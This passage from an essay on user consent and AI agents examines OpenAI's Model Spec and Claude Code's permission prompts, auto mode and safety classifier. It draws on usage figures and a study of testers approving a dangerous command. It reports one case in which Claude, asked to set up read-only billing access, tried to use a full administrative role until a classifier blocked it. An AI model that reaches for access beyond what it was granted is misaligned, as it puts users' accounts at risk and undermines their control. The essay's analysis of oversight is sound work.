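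This is a consent test, and it is stricter than agreement on a final goal because it also covers subgoals. The owners of the Go program agreed that it should win. Under OpenAI's principle, they would also have to agree, at least implicitly, to it protecting the servers in order to win. Because agreement can be implicit, the assistant must work out what its user would take for granted, like the household robot that went out for bananas, and it may get this wrong.

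Another principle is that the assistant should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. OpenAI lists this under "side effects", its term for any unwanted consequences, including those of an action that serves the agent's goal. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also recommends giving users the information they need to make informed decisions, as one way to limit the damage from the assistant's mistakes.

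OpenAI relies on the user's agreement for actions, but its limit on emotional reliance applies whether or not the user agrees. A section added in October 2025 discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees it as a companion. The section has "root" authority, the highest level, which nothing in a conversation can override, so even a user who would gladly consent to depending on the chatbot can't waive it.

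OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This would remove one motive for making people dependent, although someone still has to decide which time spent with a chatbot is beneficial. A further revision in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to the chatbots that confirmed people's suspicions.

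These documents describe intended behaviour and are not evidence of what the models do. User feedback also still affects the models. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that an update to one model's tone, relevance and conversational flow directly reflected user feedback. If that feedback resembles the ratings in the flattery experiments, it could favour flattery regardless of the written rules.

### Permission prompts

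Coding agents offer a more direct record of consent, because many of them ask before they act. Anthropic's Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, originally showed a permission prompt before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts.

Users may approve 97% of commands because they have good reason to trust the agent, or because they click out of habit. The requests may also be well chosen. If only 3% were objectionable, a user who read every prompt with perfect care would approve 97% too. The approval rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so it helps to know what users do when they should refuse.

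Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and approving the prompt did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is close to the 3% rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of every kind.

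In the earlier example of honest accounts, a reader was nine times as likely to say "yes" after a good change as after a bad one. Here, if the testers approved ordinary commands at the same 97% rate as real users, they were only about 1.1 times as likely to approve an ordinary command as a dangerous one, so a "yes" gave almost no information about the command. A refusal was more informative, because under the same assumption they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one.

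The calculation combines two groups who may behave differently. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have taken less care than programmers working on their own files. The decline over a session doesn't prove that habit was the cause, because a person can reasonably trust the next request more after fifty harmless ones. But a person who approves a dangerous command without reading it, because she trusts the agent, hasn't given informed consent to it.

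Users respond very differently when Claude Code presents a plan for the work ahead, rejecting 39% of plans. This may be partly because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one, and doesn't always mean refusing permission. Still, the rate suggests that people don't approve whatever the agent proposes. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and roughly why, while a single command may mean little out of context. If consent covers an action only as it was described to the person who agreed to it, asking people to approve a plan is often better than asking them to approve a single command.

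### Turning the prompts off

Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. In the company's later data, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

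Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it would be closer to vigilance than clicking through prompts is. But vigilance requires interrupting at the right moments, and the interruption rate doesn't measure timing. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

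The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect who keeps using the agent rather than how individuals change, since people who distrusted it probably quit long before reaching 750 sessions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programmers, who can often test or undo what an agent has done.

A user who turns off approval prompts may be consenting to let an agent act without asking about each step, but that consent has limits. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role that granted full administrative control of the account. A user who had turned off prompts to save time would be very unlikely to agree to that.

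An automated classifier stopped the attempt. It is part of auto mode, and it reviews each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the remaining 11% would have gone ahead.

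Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic didn't assign users to modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and another model graded the harm. All these figures come from a company explaining a change to its own product, so an outside replication would be useful.

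Auto mode replaces some of the user's consent with a classifier's judgement about safety. The classifier may protect her better than she protects herself, but its rules cover what Anthropic considers dangerous, and she may care about something else, such as an agent rewriting a file she had asked it to leave alone. For a few kinds of action, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, the classifier is meant to refuse even when she asks, so she must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

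From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It notified users who had never chosen a setting and switched them automatically, and it asked some of those who had chosen one whether they wanted to switch. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. A user who does nothing after the notice may be content with the change or may not have read it, so her silence is no better evidence of consent than her clicks were.

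Coding agents ask permission to edit files and run commands, but chatbots usually don't ask before giving an opinion of someone's husband. Ashton and Franklin propose asking users to consent before an item alters their preferences. Experience with Claude Code suggests that if a warning came before every item, users would soon approve them automatically, as programmers do with permission prompts. A recommender might do better to ask less often and about a larger change, such as the predicted effect of a month of posts on a user's preferences. The user could then reject the plan, as programmers often do with a coding agent's plans.
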